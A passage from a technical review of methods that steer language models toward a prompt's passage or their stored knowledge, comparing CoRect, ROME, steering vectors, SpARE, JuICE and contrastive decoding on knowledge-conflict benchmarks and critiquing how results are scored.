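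The inner product can also misrepresent what a component does. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) examines a four-layer model that completes the sentence "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the". By this measure, an attention head in the first layer affected the choice between "bottom" and "top". But the measured effect stayed the same when the head received unrelated text, so it did not depend on the sentence. The measure is misleading here because other components erase what the head writes. This is less of a risk for CoRect in the final layers, where few components remain that could erase a contribution.

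### When the remembered answer gains instead

The right answer can also lose even if nothing lowers its logit. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) examined about 2,000 cases in each of two older models where a feed-forward layer displaced the top-ranked token. On average, the strongest parts of the layer's output had almost no effect on that token's logit, and the token fell behind mostly because the logits of other tokens rose.

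Suppose a layer adds 3 to the logit of 1979 and leaves the logit of 1980 unchanged. If 1980 is the target, the inner product of its unembedding vector with the layer's output is zero, so CoRect makes no correction, even if this is the layer where the remembered answer, 1979, overtakes 1980.

Geva and colleagues found strong negative contributions to the leading token in the last few layers, where CoRect is designed to detect them. But they traced the most extreme ones to small groups of vectors, some of which promote rare tokens and seem to leave the top of the ranking unchanged. They did not have either model answer from a passage, so the study does not show how often each pattern occurs in knowledge conflicts.

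Editing is also harder when the two competing answers have similar unembedding vectors, as two neighbouring years might. Adding a multiple of w raises the logit of every token whose vector points in roughly the same direction as w. Suppose 1980 has the vector w = (2, 0), as before, and 1979 has (1.8, 1). The next table shows what the layer contributes to each year's logit.

| | Contribution to 1980 | Contribution to 1979 | Advantage to 1979 |
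|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | −2 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| After the edit, α = 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The edit cancels the layer's reduction of the 1980 logit but removes hardly any of its preference for 1979 over 1980. If the model's logits were 5 for 1980 and 6 for 1979, the edit would raise them to 7 and 7.8, and the model would still give the wrong year. With these vectors, α would have to exceed 5 for 1980 to overtake 1979. To remove the layer's preference directly, an edit would have to act on the difference between the two unembedding vectors, which requires identifying both the remembered answer and the context's answer.

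### How this differs from ROME

Ma and colleagues contrast CoRect with an older way of changing what a model recalls. ROME, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced, rewrites a fact in the model's weights. To make a model say that the Space Needle is in Paris, it works in three steps:

1. It runs the model on short texts that end with "Space Needle" and averages the activity inside one middle feed-forward layer at the last token of the name. The result, k, identifies the subject.
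2. It searches for an output vector v that makes the model answer "Paris" when the layer produces it at that token. A penalty keeps the model's other beliefs about the Space Needle from drifting.
3. It changes the layer's output weights W just enough that k now produces v, while disturbing the outputs for other inputs as little as possible.

For that subject, the layer's output changes by v − Wk. Ma and colleagues point out that ROME therefore amounts to adding a steering vector and storing it permanently in the weights. ROME acts at the subject's name, and attention still has to carry the information from there to the position where the answer appears. The search in the second step finds whatever vector works by that route, so the vector need not align with the new answer's unembedding vector, although Ma and colleagues say it is built to do so.

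The more important difference is that the search needs "Paris" as an input. ROME can't be used to find out what a passage says, and a system that already knew the answer could print it. The new fact also stays in the weights when the next prompt contains a different passage. CoRect picks its target from the current prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. (Yu and colleagues class it among methods that require training, but it needs none.)

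Permanent edits can also damage a model. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that ROME edits raised GPT-2 XL's mean perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 17.80 to 44.51. The edits also did not erase the old facts, because pruning the edited model with a learned mask brought back the original fact in roughly 75% to 90% of cases, depending on the type of fact.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested nine later methods that locate and edit facts in a similar way. Among thousands of edits, they changed the models' stored answer for the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edited models tended to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English" too. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this kind of error occurred in 52% to 89% of cases on three datasets, but in only 4% to 8%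 on a fourth. Liu and colleagues suspect that such edits tie the subject's name to the new token and largely bypass the words in between. CoRect is less exposed to this error because each target is computed from the whole prompt, so a "not" can change the target. But the correction then makes that token more likely regardless of what the sentence means.

### An edit aimed at one token

CoRect doesn't need the answer in advance because it guesses it. Suppose a passage on the right to buy contains so much about Thatcher's election that the first stage selects 1979. The second stage will then cancel whatever makes 1979 less likely, so the edit will strengthen the prior instead of weakening it.

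Ma and colleagues accept that the selected token is not always the best one to output, but argue that the edit uses it as a direction and leaves the model free to output something else. A slightly wrong target therefore doesn't necessarily make the answer wrong. In their examples, direct decoding produced "Ciff Richard" and "liba Gaga", while rectification produced "Cliff Richard" and "Lady Gaga". When the model had to find the winner of season 5 of *Worst Cooks in America* in a table, direct decoding named Lance Green, while rectification correctly named Amber Brauner.

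How loosely the model follows a bad target depends on two quantities. Let S be the total amount by which the feed-forward layers lower the target's logit, and g the gap between the target and the leading token. If the correction reaches the output intact and does not affect the leading token, the target takes the lead when

α · S > g.

A nonsense fragment usually starts with a much lower logit than the right answer. If the right answer has a logit of 7 and the fragment −4, cancelling a suppression of 3 raises the fragment only to −1, which is still too low for it to be chosen. A wrong name from the same passage may start much closer. If it starts at 5.5, cancelling a suppression of 2 would raise it to 7.5, above the right answer. So the reply is more convincing for misspelt fragments than for plausible wrong answers, despite the example of Amber Brauner.

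The examples also don't show what the unedited model would have answered. If it would have said "Lady Gaga" anyway, the edit was just too weak to do any harm and did not recover the right answer from a bad target.

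## What other internal edits move a model toward its context?

CoRect has to pick the answer's next token before it can edit anything. Other internal edits skip that step and make the model rely more on its context in general. The rest of the network must still find the answer in that context.

Most of these edits work best in the middle layers, perhaps because an edit there can affect the logits differently for different questions. Leaving normalisation aside, adding the same vector v to the final hidden state changes the logit of token t by w(t)·v for every question. This is a fixed logit bias, so it cannot favour "1980" for a question about housing and "France" for one about football. A vector added halfway through the network can also change how later layers use the passage.

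### One vector for every question

A *steering vector* is a fixed direction that a program adds to the hidden state to shift a model's behaviour. Anand, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *ContextFocus*, built one from 1,501 NQ-Swap questions. For each question, the model read two prompts. One contained an instruction to answer from the context, the passage and the question, while the other contained only the question. The vector is the average difference between the hidden states at the last token of each prompt:

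v = average of h(instruction, passage, question) − h(question).

The instruction came in 20 wordings, chosen at random, so that the vector would not depend on any one of them. The method adds 2v to the hidden state at one layer for every new token the model generates. Anand and colleagues tested each layer on 200 further NQ-Swap questions and chose layer 13 for Llama-3.1-8B, 11 for Mistral-7B and 32 for Llama-3.1-70B.

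The method needs little data. A vector built from 1,500 examples took about 13 minutes to compute and was almost identical to one built from 13,500 (cosine similarity 0.9999). The choice of examples may matter more. On single-step questions from ConFiQA, a benchmark of passages containing planted false facts, unsteered Llama-3.1-8B gave the passage's answer 35% of the time. The NQ-Swap vector raised this to 71%, but for unclear reasons, vectors built from ConFiQA's own training questions reached only 55%.

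The vector seems to act like a strong instruction to stick to the text. Without steering, the model often corrected the planted error. When told that the basketball player Kyle Korver was a center, it replied that he was actually a shooting guard. With steering, it repeated that he was a center. Steering also shortened Llama's answers from 31 tokens to 16 on average, probably in part because such corrections disappeared. When given a passage about the first Harry Potter book and a question about the fifth, the steered model replied that the passage didn't contain the answer instead of answering from memory.

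Anand and colleagues also built vectors that isolated the effect of the passage or the instruction, and tested them on NQ-Swap with Llama-3.1-8B.

| Vector | Passage's answer | Original answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5% | 22.8% |
| Passage only: h(passage, question) − h(question) | 67.0% | 11.4% |
| Instruction only: h(instruction, passage, question) − h(passage, question) | 64.0% | 18.1% |
| Both (ContextFocus) | 75.4% | 8.0% |

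The ContextFocus paper concludes that contrasting the passage and the instruction jointly captures context-following better than contrasting either alone. But the ContextFocus vector is the sum of the other two (see the formulas in the table), so it is probably longer and changes the hidden state more at the same multiplier. Rescaling all three vectors to the same length would show how much of the advantage comes from the direction.

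### A direction that works both ways

Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, looked for a single direction that could move a model toward either its memory or its context, using four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. To find it, they selected questions that a model answered correctly in five wordings but got wrong when a false passage came first. They then averaged the hidden states at the last token of the prompt, separately with and without the passage.

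The two averages also determine which layer to edit. Lou and colleagues computed the cosine between them at each layer and chose the layer with the lowest cosine, where the passage had turned the hidden state furthest. They excluded the final layer, where the difference may reflect only the answer already chosen. This gave layer 10 for Llama-3.1-8B, 16 for Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, and 21 for Qwen3-8B. As a check, they tried the edit at every layer and found that layers with lower cosines generally gave stronger control.

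The direction v is the average without the passage minus the average with it, and the edit is

h′ = h + αv.

A positive α pushes the model toward memory and a negative α toward the context. The edit changes only the last token of the prompt, whereas ContextFocus changes every token of the answer. The edit can still affect later tokens because they attend to the edited position.

One test question is when the right-to-buy scheme started. Given an altered passage, Gemma answered "March 31". As α increased, its answer became "March 31, 1980" and then "March 1980". Gemma had evidently memorized the right year, unlike the models in the *CoRect* example.

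Lou and colleagues computed the direction by comparing prompts with and without a passage, so it may partly represent the presence of any extra text. To test this, they built two more directions, one from passages that agreed with the correct answer and one from passages unrelated to the question. The original direction worked best, but the others had cosine similarities of 0.87 to 0.90 with it. On ParaConflict, Li and colleagues' set of false statements about capitals, athletes and other subjects, steering toward memory with the original direction raised the share of remembered answers from 15.9% to 86.5%. The direction built from unrelated passages raised it to 74.0%. Much of the push toward memory may therefore come from making the hidden state look as if there were no passage.

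Lou and colleagues also tested the model without the conflicting passages. Pushing it toward memory lowered its accuracy on facts it knew from 100% to between 81% and 98%, depending on the dataset, which should not happen if the edit simply strengthened recall. Pushing it toward the context lowered accuracy to between 86% and 92%.

They also tried making the edit between the attention and feed-forward parts of the chosen layer, instead of after both. They argue that the later position works better because the feed-forward layer contributes to the signal, but the results are mixed. Gemma gave the remembered answer 80.9% of the time with the later position and 33.8% with the earlier one. When the edit pushed Mistral toward the context, the earlier position worked better, at 71.1% compared with 60.2%.

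### Retrieval, conversations and rules

Lou and colleagues then applied the NQ-Swap direction, without refitting it, to seven tasks in which the prompt supplies information or instructions. The table shows scores before and after steering.

| Task | What the prompt supplies | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGB | False retrieved passages | 62.0 → 82.0 | 72.0 → 79.0 | 71.0 → 88.0 | 81.0 → 86.0 |
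| CRAG | Web search results | 23.7 → 25.8 | 27.5 → 30.0 | 26.6 → 27.7 | 27.3 → 28.5 |
| LoCoMo | Long conversations | 8.5 → 13.2 | 9.8 → 13.1 | 8.8 → 10.5 | 9.4 → 10.7 |
| LoCoMo-Plus | An earlier remark that bears on a later message | 32.7 → 36.7 | 28.2 → 45.4 | 9.2 → 17.2 | 32.7 → 35.9 |
| LongMemEval | Dated chat histories | 43.2 → 45.4 | 42.8 → 43.8 | 42.0 → 44.2 | 40.2 → 41.6 |
| IFEval | Rules about format and wording | 33.6 → 35.0 | 34.9 → 36.2 | 29.2 → 30.5 | 25.1 → 29.4 |
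| FollowBench | Rules of several kinds | 14.5 → 14.9 | 15.7 → 18.3 | 16.1 → 17.0 | 14.9 → 15.9 |

Every score rose, which is impressive for a direction learned from short factual questions. The largest gains are mostly on RGB, and most of the others are below 5 points. RGB has only 100 questions and counts the false passage's answer as correct. For example, it counts as a success when the model changes its answer for the winner of the 2017 French presidential election from Emmanuel Macron to Marine Le Pen.

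Formatting rules rarely conflict with a fact learned in training, so the small gains on these rules suggest that the direction makes models rely more on the prompt in general. Lou and colleagues similarly suggest that these tasks share a direction for taking in outside information.

The published examples list α values between 0.5 and 2 for answers that follow the prompt more closely, but by the paper's definition, a positive α should favour memory. Perhaps the sign convention changed between experiments.

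### Sparse features

Steering vectors include everything that differs on average between two sets of prompts. *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (Zhao, Devoto and colleagues, 2025) introduces SpARE, a method designed to change only the parts that relate to which source the model uses.

It relies on a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a very long list. The hidden state of Llama3-8B has 4,096 numbers, and the list has 131,072 directions, called *features*. The encoder gives each feature an activation z(i), which is zero for most features and never negative. The decoder then approximately rebuilds the hidden state:

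h ≈ b + Σ z(i)·f(i),

where f(i) is the direction of feature i and b is a constant vector. Because only a few features can be active at once, researchers hope that each will stand for one recognisable thing.

SpARE uses these features in four steps:

1. It runs the model on questions with conflicting passages and sorts the answers by whether they came from the passage or from memory.
2. For each feature, it estimates the *mutual information* between the activation and the source of the answer, meaning how much the activation reveals about which source the model used. It keeps the most informative features.
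3. It assigns each of these features to the source for which its average activation is higher.
4. At the last token of a new prompt, it subtracts the features of the unwanted source and adds those of the wanted one.

The amount SpARE adds to or subtracts from each feature depends on the current prompt. If a feature of the unwanted source typically has an activation of 5 but is now at 3, SpARE subtracts only 3, so the activation doesn't fall below zero. If a feature of the wanted source has the same values, SpARE adds 2 to bring it up to 5.

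However, the method then multiplies both amounts by α, which Zhao, Devoto and colleagues set to 2 for Llama3-8B. If an activation is 3, SpARE subtracts 6, leaving −3, a value the autoencoder itself could never produce. At this strength, SpARE removes the feature and also pushes the hidden state in the opposite direction.

Their ablations on NQ-Swap, with models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, show how much the method's parts depend on each other. Subtracting features without adding any reduced exact match to zero for both the passage's answer and the remembered one. Adding features without subtracting any did worse than making no edit. Editing features by the same amounts for every prompt gave results close to those of the unedited model.

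Zhao, Devoto and colleagues take the zero scores as evidence that subtraction effectively removes the original behaviour. But if those features only favoured one source, the model should have given the other source's answer at least sometimes after they were subtracted. The features may also carry information that the model needs to answer at all, or the subtraction may have been too strong.

The autoencoder also loses information the model needs. Replacing the hidden state with the autoencoder's edited reconstruction reduced accuracy almost to zero, so SpARE adds its changes to the original hidden state instead.

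Selecting the features takes only about 128 examples, but training an autoencoder for a single layer of Llama2-7B took 10 billion tokens and about 300 GPU hours. Public autoencoders already existed for the other two models.

Zhao, Devoto and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to tell from a hidden state whether the passage conflicted with the model's memory. The classifiers were most accurate in the middle layers, where editing a single layer also worked best. A system could therefore check for a conflict first and edit only if it found one.

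### Attention heads and running twice

Jin and colleagues' PH3 is the earliest of these methods to target attention heads. It builds on their division of heads into memory heads and context heads, and finds each kind by *patching*, which means replacing a head's output with one from another run and measuring how the answer changes. PH3 removes the memory heads to make a model follow its context, or the context heads to make it answer from memory. The original version needs 200 examples to find these heads.

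Li and colleagues found that some heads switch roles between prompts, and their method, JuICE (short for "Just Run Twice"), allows for this when it selects heads. It scales each head's output up or down and measures the effect on the probability of the wanted answer for several kinds of conflict. It discards any head that lowers this probability in any of them, then keeps the few with the largest total effect, typically five. The selection uses just four examples.

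The selected heads can also interfere with one another. In Li and colleagues' two-layer model, suppressing the first head switches the second from copying to recall, so suppressing both also removes the remembered answer.

JuICE avoids this, but it has to run the model twice. In the first run, it changes nothing and saves the output of each selected head. In the second, it adds a positive or negative multiple of those saved outputs. If the prompt falsely says that the capital of France is Rome, the second head copies "Rome" in the first run. In the second run, that head recalls "Paris", and JuICE subtracts only the saved "Rome".

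The table compares the methods on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2b. The first three columns give the percentage of questions the model answers correctly from memory, averaged over six kinds of fact. The last column gives the average score on five tests of context-following.

| Method | Memory, no conflict | Memory, one false sentence | Memory, false paragraph | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 78.1 | 11.3 | 0.2 | 45.0 |
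| PH3, 200 examples | 61.2 | 41.1 | 42.4 | 60.0 |
| JuICE, run once | 76.7 | 59.4 | 52.7 | 52.4 |
| JuICE | 79.1 | 75.3 | 73.4 | 66.2 |

Running the model twice added about 14 points on context-following and 21 on false paragraphs. For Llama2-7B, the gains were 18 and 12 points. PH3 lowered accuracy even without a conflict, which suggests that some of the heads it removed also helped the model recall facts. When PH3 had only four examples for finding those heads, it recovered almost no accuracy on the false paragraphs.

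JuICE's heads also transferred well to other kinds of questions. For the memory tests, Li and colleagues selected the heads using only questions about capitals, yet these heads worked on questions about authors, company founders and athletes' sports. PH3's heads for capitals worked for official languages but not for company headquarters.

### Amplifying the context

A method can also strengthen the passage's contribution instead of weakening the prior. In *Resonant Context Anchoring*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) suggest that a model's attention often finds the right part of the passage but retrieves too weak a signal, which the feed-forward layers then overpower. Their diagnosis is close to that of Ma and colleagues, but their method does not edit the feed-forward outputs.

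An attention head gives every earlier token a score s for how well it matches what the head is looking for. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the head adds up the tokens' *value vectors*, which carry their information, in proportion to those weights. Resonant Context Anchoring keeps the weights but multiplies the value vector of each context token by

1 + γ·ln(1 + exp(s)),

where γ sets the strength. With γ = 0.1, a token with a score of 3 gets about 30% more signal, a token at 0 gets 7% more, and a token at −3 gets only 0.5% more. The method needs no examples to compute a vector or select heads, and it adds very little computation. Zhao, Gao and colleagues report that it improved context-following on NQ-Swap and in summaries with Llama-3 models of 8 and 70 billion parameters.

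They describe the method as separating which tokens a head attends to from how strong a signal it retrieves. The separation is incomplete because a token's contribution is its weight times its multiplier. A token with a score of 3 normally gets 7.4 times the weight of a token with a score of 1, and with γ = 0.1 the ratio becomes about 8.5. If a head attends to the wrong year in the right-to-buy passage, the method amplifies that year.

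The formula also treats a score above zero as a sign of a good match, but softmax depends only on differences between scores. If one token scores −4 and the others score far lower, the head attends almost entirely to that token, but the formula strengthens it by only about 0.2%.

Zhao, Gao and colleagues argue mathematically that the method necessarily strengthens the context relative to the prior. The argument assumes that the prior's contribution stays about the same, but later feed-forward layers take the amplified hidden state as input and may respond differently.

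IRCAN, an earlier method, identifies individual neurons that respond to the context and changes their weights. In Lou and colleagues' tests, it could also make Llama-3.1-8B rely more on memory, raising the share of remembered answers on NQ-Swap from 33.7% to 49.5%. Their own direction raised the share to 56.8%.

### Is copying easier to induce than recall?

Zhao, Devoto and colleagues found that every method they tested was more effective at moving a model toward its context than toward its memory. Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) argue for a similar asymmetry in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, using three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters.

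Their steering vector isolates the choice of source more cleanly than the vectors from ContextFocus or Lou and colleagues, because both sides of the comparison include a passage. For a question about Elkhorn Ridge, which is in Antarctica, the relevant passage says that the ridge is in the Americas, while the irrelevant one mentions the Americas only as a source of garden seeds. Both passages contain the same wrong answer, but only the relevant one gives it as the ridge's location. The vector is the average hidden state with the irrelevant passages minus the average with the relevant ones, over 7,642 examples.

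Farahani and colleagues made the models copy from the passage with an edit of strength −3, which worked at any of several positions in the prompt. Making the models recall the true answer required a strength of +30, worked only at the tokens of the wrong answer, and sharply increased perplexity. The researchers conclude that copying is easy to reactivate, but that restoring recall requires suppressing the context, which is more fragile.

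The tenfold difference is imprecise because the experiments tested only strengths of 1, 3, 30 and 100 in each direction, and the strength that recall needs could lie anywhere between two of these. In Gemma2-2B, the best layer was also 6 for recall but 12 for copying. Hidden states usually grow longer with depth, so the same multiplier may make a larger change at layer 12.

Recall also succeeded more often than copying once the push was strong enough. On PopQA, the three models' highest exact-match scores were 66%, 74% and 25% for recall, against 34%, 46% and 15% for copying. However, the copying test was less natural. In the recall test, the passage plainly stated a false answer. In the copying test, it said something like "Official logs include the Americas entry", which doesn't answer the question, so the model had to repeat a name that the passage gave no reason to choose.

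Lou and colleagues reran SpARE on NQ-Swap with closely related models, which provides another comparison. The table gives the percentage of answers from each source before and after steering the model toward that source.

| Test of SpARE | Toward the context | Toward memory |
|---|---|---|
| Original, Llama3-8B | 42.7 → 77.7 | 26.6 → 47.5 |
| Lou and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.4 → 52.7 | 33.7 → 58.7 |
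| Original, Gemma-2-9B | 46.0 → 73.8 | 26.3 → 44.1 |
| Lou and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B-IT | 52.6 → 68.3 | 32.8 → 77.3 |

The context gained more than memory in the original tests, but less in the later ones. Lou and colleagues' own direction also moved three of their four models further toward memory than toward the context.

Differences in the tests could explain much of this. Zhao, Devoto and colleagues put three solved examples in each prompt to fix the answer format and scored answers by exact match. Lou and colleagues let chat models answer freely and counted an answer only if it contained one of the two candidates and not the other. If a chat model says a season had 360 episodes according to the passage but really had 23, that answer counts for neither source, which makes it harder to score a success for the context.

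Lou and colleagues also tested only questions that the model could answer without a passage, which NQ-Swap alone doesn't ensure. Without such a filter, some attempts to push the model toward its memory must fail because it doesn't know the answer. Missing knowledge can't explain the asymmetry in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, since Farahani and colleagues also checked that their models knew the answers.

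These results show that a model usually retains its remembered answer even when it gives the context's answer instead. False paragraphs cut Gemma-2b's correct answers from 78.1% to 0.2%, and rescaling a few heads brought them back to 73.4%. This supports Zhang and Lin's view that a context can change the answer without erasing the memory, which their own measurements could not establish. The results don't establish whether a prior is generally harder or easier to displace than a context.

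It also suggests that edits toward the context mostly change which source the model uses. They leave the weights unchanged, and an edit in the opposite direction can bring the remembered answer back. Some remembered answers are hard to displace even for one reply. Lou and colleagues altered a passage to name Kentucky as the country that borders both Belarus and Romania. The model still answered Ukraine when they edited it toward the context at several strengths.

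## Which works better when the two are tested side by side?

In most published comparisons, editing a model's hidden states makes it follow the context more reliably than methods that act on its output. However, the researchers usually developed the editing method themselves, and its advantage depends on the prompt and on how they score the answers.

### The same target, forced or used as a guide

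Ma and colleagues ran the most direct test, comparing CoRect's edit with emitting the target token that guides it. Both versions choose the target by the same rule, so the test compares two ways of using the same token. Editing was more accurate than forcing with every model. They plot the accuracies but don't state the margins in the text.

The three examples of forcing going wrong show two kinds of error. In two of them, "Ciff Richard" and "liba Gaga", a bad token near the start garbled the name. A reader could still identify both singers, but a program that looks for the exact name would mark both answers wrong. A mask that permits only whole words from the passage would almost certainly have prevented these two errors.

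Naming Lance Green instead of Amber Brauner as the winner of a cooking contest is a more serious error. The name is well formed but is the wrong person's, presumably that of another contestant in the same table. A mask would have allowed it. The selection rule picked the wrong target, and because of forcing, the model could not output a different name.

Three examples are too few to tell whether forcing's errors are mostly garbled names or mostly wrong people. Mostly garbled names would mainly show that choosing word fragments one at a time is a poor way to write names, whereas mostly wrong people would show that the model's own choice is often more accurate than the selection rule's.

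The test also changes both where the method acts and how strongly it acts. Rectification acts inside the model and is far weaker than forcing, which in effect raises the target's probability to 1. Adding a similarly limited bonus to the target's logit at the output would separate the two effects. Without that comparison, the result shows that a limited intervention works better than forcing every token, but not that the intervention has to happen inside the model.

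### CoRect against contrastive decoding

Ma and colleagues also compared CoRect with CAD and two of its successors on six question-answering datasets. The table gives exact match on NQ-Swap and the average over all six.

| Model | Test | Ordinary | CAD | COIECD | AdaCAD | CoRect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-instruct | NQ-Swap | 70.54 | 79.37 | 78.56 | 73.14 | 80.15 |
| | Average | 66.89 | 67.84 | 69.06 | 67.27 | 72.95 |
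| LLaMA3-8B-instruct | NQ-Swap | 60.67 | 80.10 | 70.39 | 67.37 | 79.32 |
| | Average | 63.08 | 66.62 | 64.17 | 64.14 | 68.50 |
| Mistral-7B | NQ-Swap | 44.51 | 65.72 | 42.96 | 63.99 | 70.37 |
| | Average | 47.28 | 51.53 | 49.35 | 50.75 | 59.03 |
| LLaMA2-13B-chat | NQ-Swap | 49.29 | 74.59 | 54.41 | 57.69 | 76.52 |
| | Average | 40.06 | 50.80 | 44.01 | 42.46 | 53.51 |

CoRect had the best average with every model and the best score in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset. One of its four losses was with LLaMA3-8B on NQ-Swap, where CAD scored 80.10 and CoRect scored 79.32. With 4,000 questions, a gap that small could easily be due to chance, and so could CoRect's equally small lead with Qwen.

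CoRect's main advantage over CAD seems to be on ordinary questions rather than on conflicts. NQ-Swap is the only one of the six datasets designed to create conflicts, and CAD's improvement there was 82% to 104% of CoRect's. CoRect's lead was larger on the other five, averaging 2.4 to 8.1 points. Part of that lead arose because CAD made results worse on the unaltered Natural Questions, where it lowered Mistral-7B's score from 46.34 to 33.50 while CoRect raised it to 56.31.

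Some of CoRect's gains have little to do with memory. TabMWP contains arithmetic problems about tables, such as finding the mean size of several friends' coin collections. A model can't know the answer without the table, yet CoRect raised Qwen's score from 59.90 to 70.60 and Mistral's from 25.20 to 38.50. CoRect probably made the models better at using the table or at giving the answer in the expected form.

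The comparison also favours CoRect slightly. Ma and colleagues took CAD's strength, α = 1, from the original CAD paper. They chose CoRect's settings after trying several on Natural Questions and XSum, which are also among the test datasets.

In the summarization tests, LLaMA-3-8B wrote the summaries, and AlignScore, an automatic metric, measured how well the source supported them. Two of the datasets consist of news articles, while TofuEval uses dialogues, and each summary must focus on a given topic.

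| Method | CNN/Daily Mail | XSum | TofuEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 91.48 | 77.65 | 43.65 |
| CAD, α = 0.5 | 76.91 | 67.00 | 50.33 |
| COIECD | 91.63 | 81.06 | 49.61 |
| AdaCAD | 91.87 | 82.02 | 57.11 |
| CoRect | 92.88 | 83.30 | 69.45 |

CAD made the news summaries much less faithful. In 2023, Shi and colleagues found the opposite with the older LLaMA-30B, also at α = 0.5 and on articles from the same newspapers, but they measured consistency differently. The newer model's summaries were already faithful, which left CAD little to improve but doesn't explain a fall of almost 15 points. AdaCAD, which varies the strength of the contrast, improved all three scores, so the harm more likely came from CAD's fixed strength than from the contrast itself.

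### Why CAD helps in one paper and fails in another

CAD improved the average across six datasets for all four models in Ma and colleagues' tests. Jiang and colleagues found that CAD at the same strength made results much worse on several of the same datasets. The next table compares the two groups' scores for the instruction-tuned models they both tested.

| Model and dataset | Ma and colleagues, ordinary → CAD | Jiang and colleagues, ordinary → CAD |
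|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 69.49 → 67.28 | 0.88 → 4.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 76.85 → 76.75 | 3.15 → 1.25 |
| LLaMA3-8B, Natural Questions | 68.72 → 68.17 | 31.08 → 21.17 |
| LLaMA3-8B, TriviaQA | 80.30 → 81.20 | 37.00 → 8.85 |
| LLaMA2-13B, Natural Questions | 44.15 → 46.88 | 20.57 → 13.87 |
| LLaMA2-13B, TriviaQA | 55.60 → 63.55 | 37.10 → 12.00 |

The scores for ordinary decoding already differ, by almost 69 points for Qwen on Natural Questions. The disagreement therefore exists even without CAD, and scoring is probably the main reason.

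Jiang and colleagues allowed 32 tokens per answer and required the first line to match the reference exactly, apart from minor normalisation. Their prompt told the model to use only the references but didn't ask for a short answer, and Qwen replied in full sentences. When asked who had worked out what stars are mainly made of, it correctly named Cecilia Payne-Gaposchkin but repeated the rest of the question, so the answer counted as wrong. Jiang and colleagues therefore judge Qwen by F1, which gives partial credit for shared words.

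Ma and colleagues seem to have scored answers more leniently, although they also call their measure exact match. They present "Cliff Richard sang the song..." as a success when the reference answer is "Cliff Richard". If a response only has to contain the reference answer, extra words don't lower its score, and copying a sentence from the passage would often count as correct. Such copying was the most common effect of CAD on Llama3-8B in Jiang and colleagues' tests.

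Lenient scoring would still count some of these failures. The output "Greenland" doesn't contain the answer "Greenland shark", and a row of underscores contains no answer. Jiang and colleagues saw these failures in base models, whereas at least three of Ma and colleagues' four models were instruction-tuned. But tuning accounts for only part of the difference. Across Jiang and colleagues' five benchmarks, CAD lowered average exact match by 22, 20 and 14 points for the base versions of Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Llama2-13B, and by 16, 13 and 13 points for the tuned versions.

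The two papers also score some conflicts in opposite ways, since an answer taken from a false passage is correct on NQ-Swap but wrong in TriState-Bench's resistance cases. Jiang and colleagues did not test on NQ-Swap, where CAD has its largest gains.

CAD at α = 1 therefore seems to make models follow a conflicting passage more often, but with less tidy answers. The strict score is the right measure for software that reads a date or a name directly from the output. A person reading the answer may care more about whether it contains the right fact, which lenient scoring checks, but lenient scoring can also reward a model for copying half the passage.

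### SpARE against CAD and worked examples

Zhao, Devoto and colleagues compared CAD with SpARE on base models, with three solved examples in every prompt. They also tested *in-context learning*, in which the solved examples themselves show the model which source to follow. They used NQ-Swap and MacNoise, a set of questions with altered retrieved passages. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the passage.

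| Method | Llama3-8B, NQ-Swap | Gemma-2-9B, NQ-Swap | Llama3-8B, MacNoise | Gemma-2-9B, MacNoise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 42.69 | 45.96 | 69.36 | 59.25 |
| In-context learning | 73.35 | 70.19 | 51.75 | 47.24 |
| CAD | 65.65 | 63.10 | 78.69 | 64.12 |
| SpARE | 77.69 | 73.78 | 92.24 | 87.96 |

SpARE beat CAD by 11 to 24 points across both datasets and all three models, including Llama2-7B. This is better evidence for editing hidden states than CoRect's results on NQ-Swap, because small differences in scoring can't explain such a large gap. CAD still raised every score, even though a response had to match the answer exactly, possibly because the solved examples kept its answers short.

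On NQ-Swap, putting three well-chosen examples in the prompt worked better than CAD and came within 3 to 6 points of SpARE. But on MacNoise, the same approach made the models follow the passage less often than they did without steering.

When a model already gave the passage's answer, CAD preserved it more often than any other method tested. SpARE's lead therefore came from changing answers, as a method for resolving conflicts should, but it also changed some that needed no correction.

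SpARE's 12-point lead over CAD with Llama3-8B is hard to generalise because SpARE gained far less when Lou and colleagues reran it on a closely related model.

### Prompting and training as baselines

Changing the prompt is much easier than either kind of intervention, so a method should at least improve the results of a good prompt. Anand and colleagues tested this with their steering vector, ContextFocus, and a prompt that presents the passage as something Bob said and asks for the answer "in Bob's opinion". The model can then repeat a false statement as Bob's opinion rather than as fact.

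They also tested ContextDPO, which fine-tunes the model to prefer answers that agree with the context. Their tests used ConFiQA, whose three subsets contain single-step questions, multi-step questions with one planted falsehood, and multi-step questions with several. The table shows the percentage of answers that followed the passage, averaged over the three subsets.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | With Bob prompt | Mistral-7B | With Bob prompt |
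|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 26.0 | 45.8 | 36.0 | 48.4 |
| COIECD | 28.1 | 49.4 | 40.3 | 52.8 |
| ContextFocus | 59.6 | 58.4 | 47.8 | 59.0 |
| ContextDPO (trained) | 54.1 | 66.7 | 49.3 | 63.9 |

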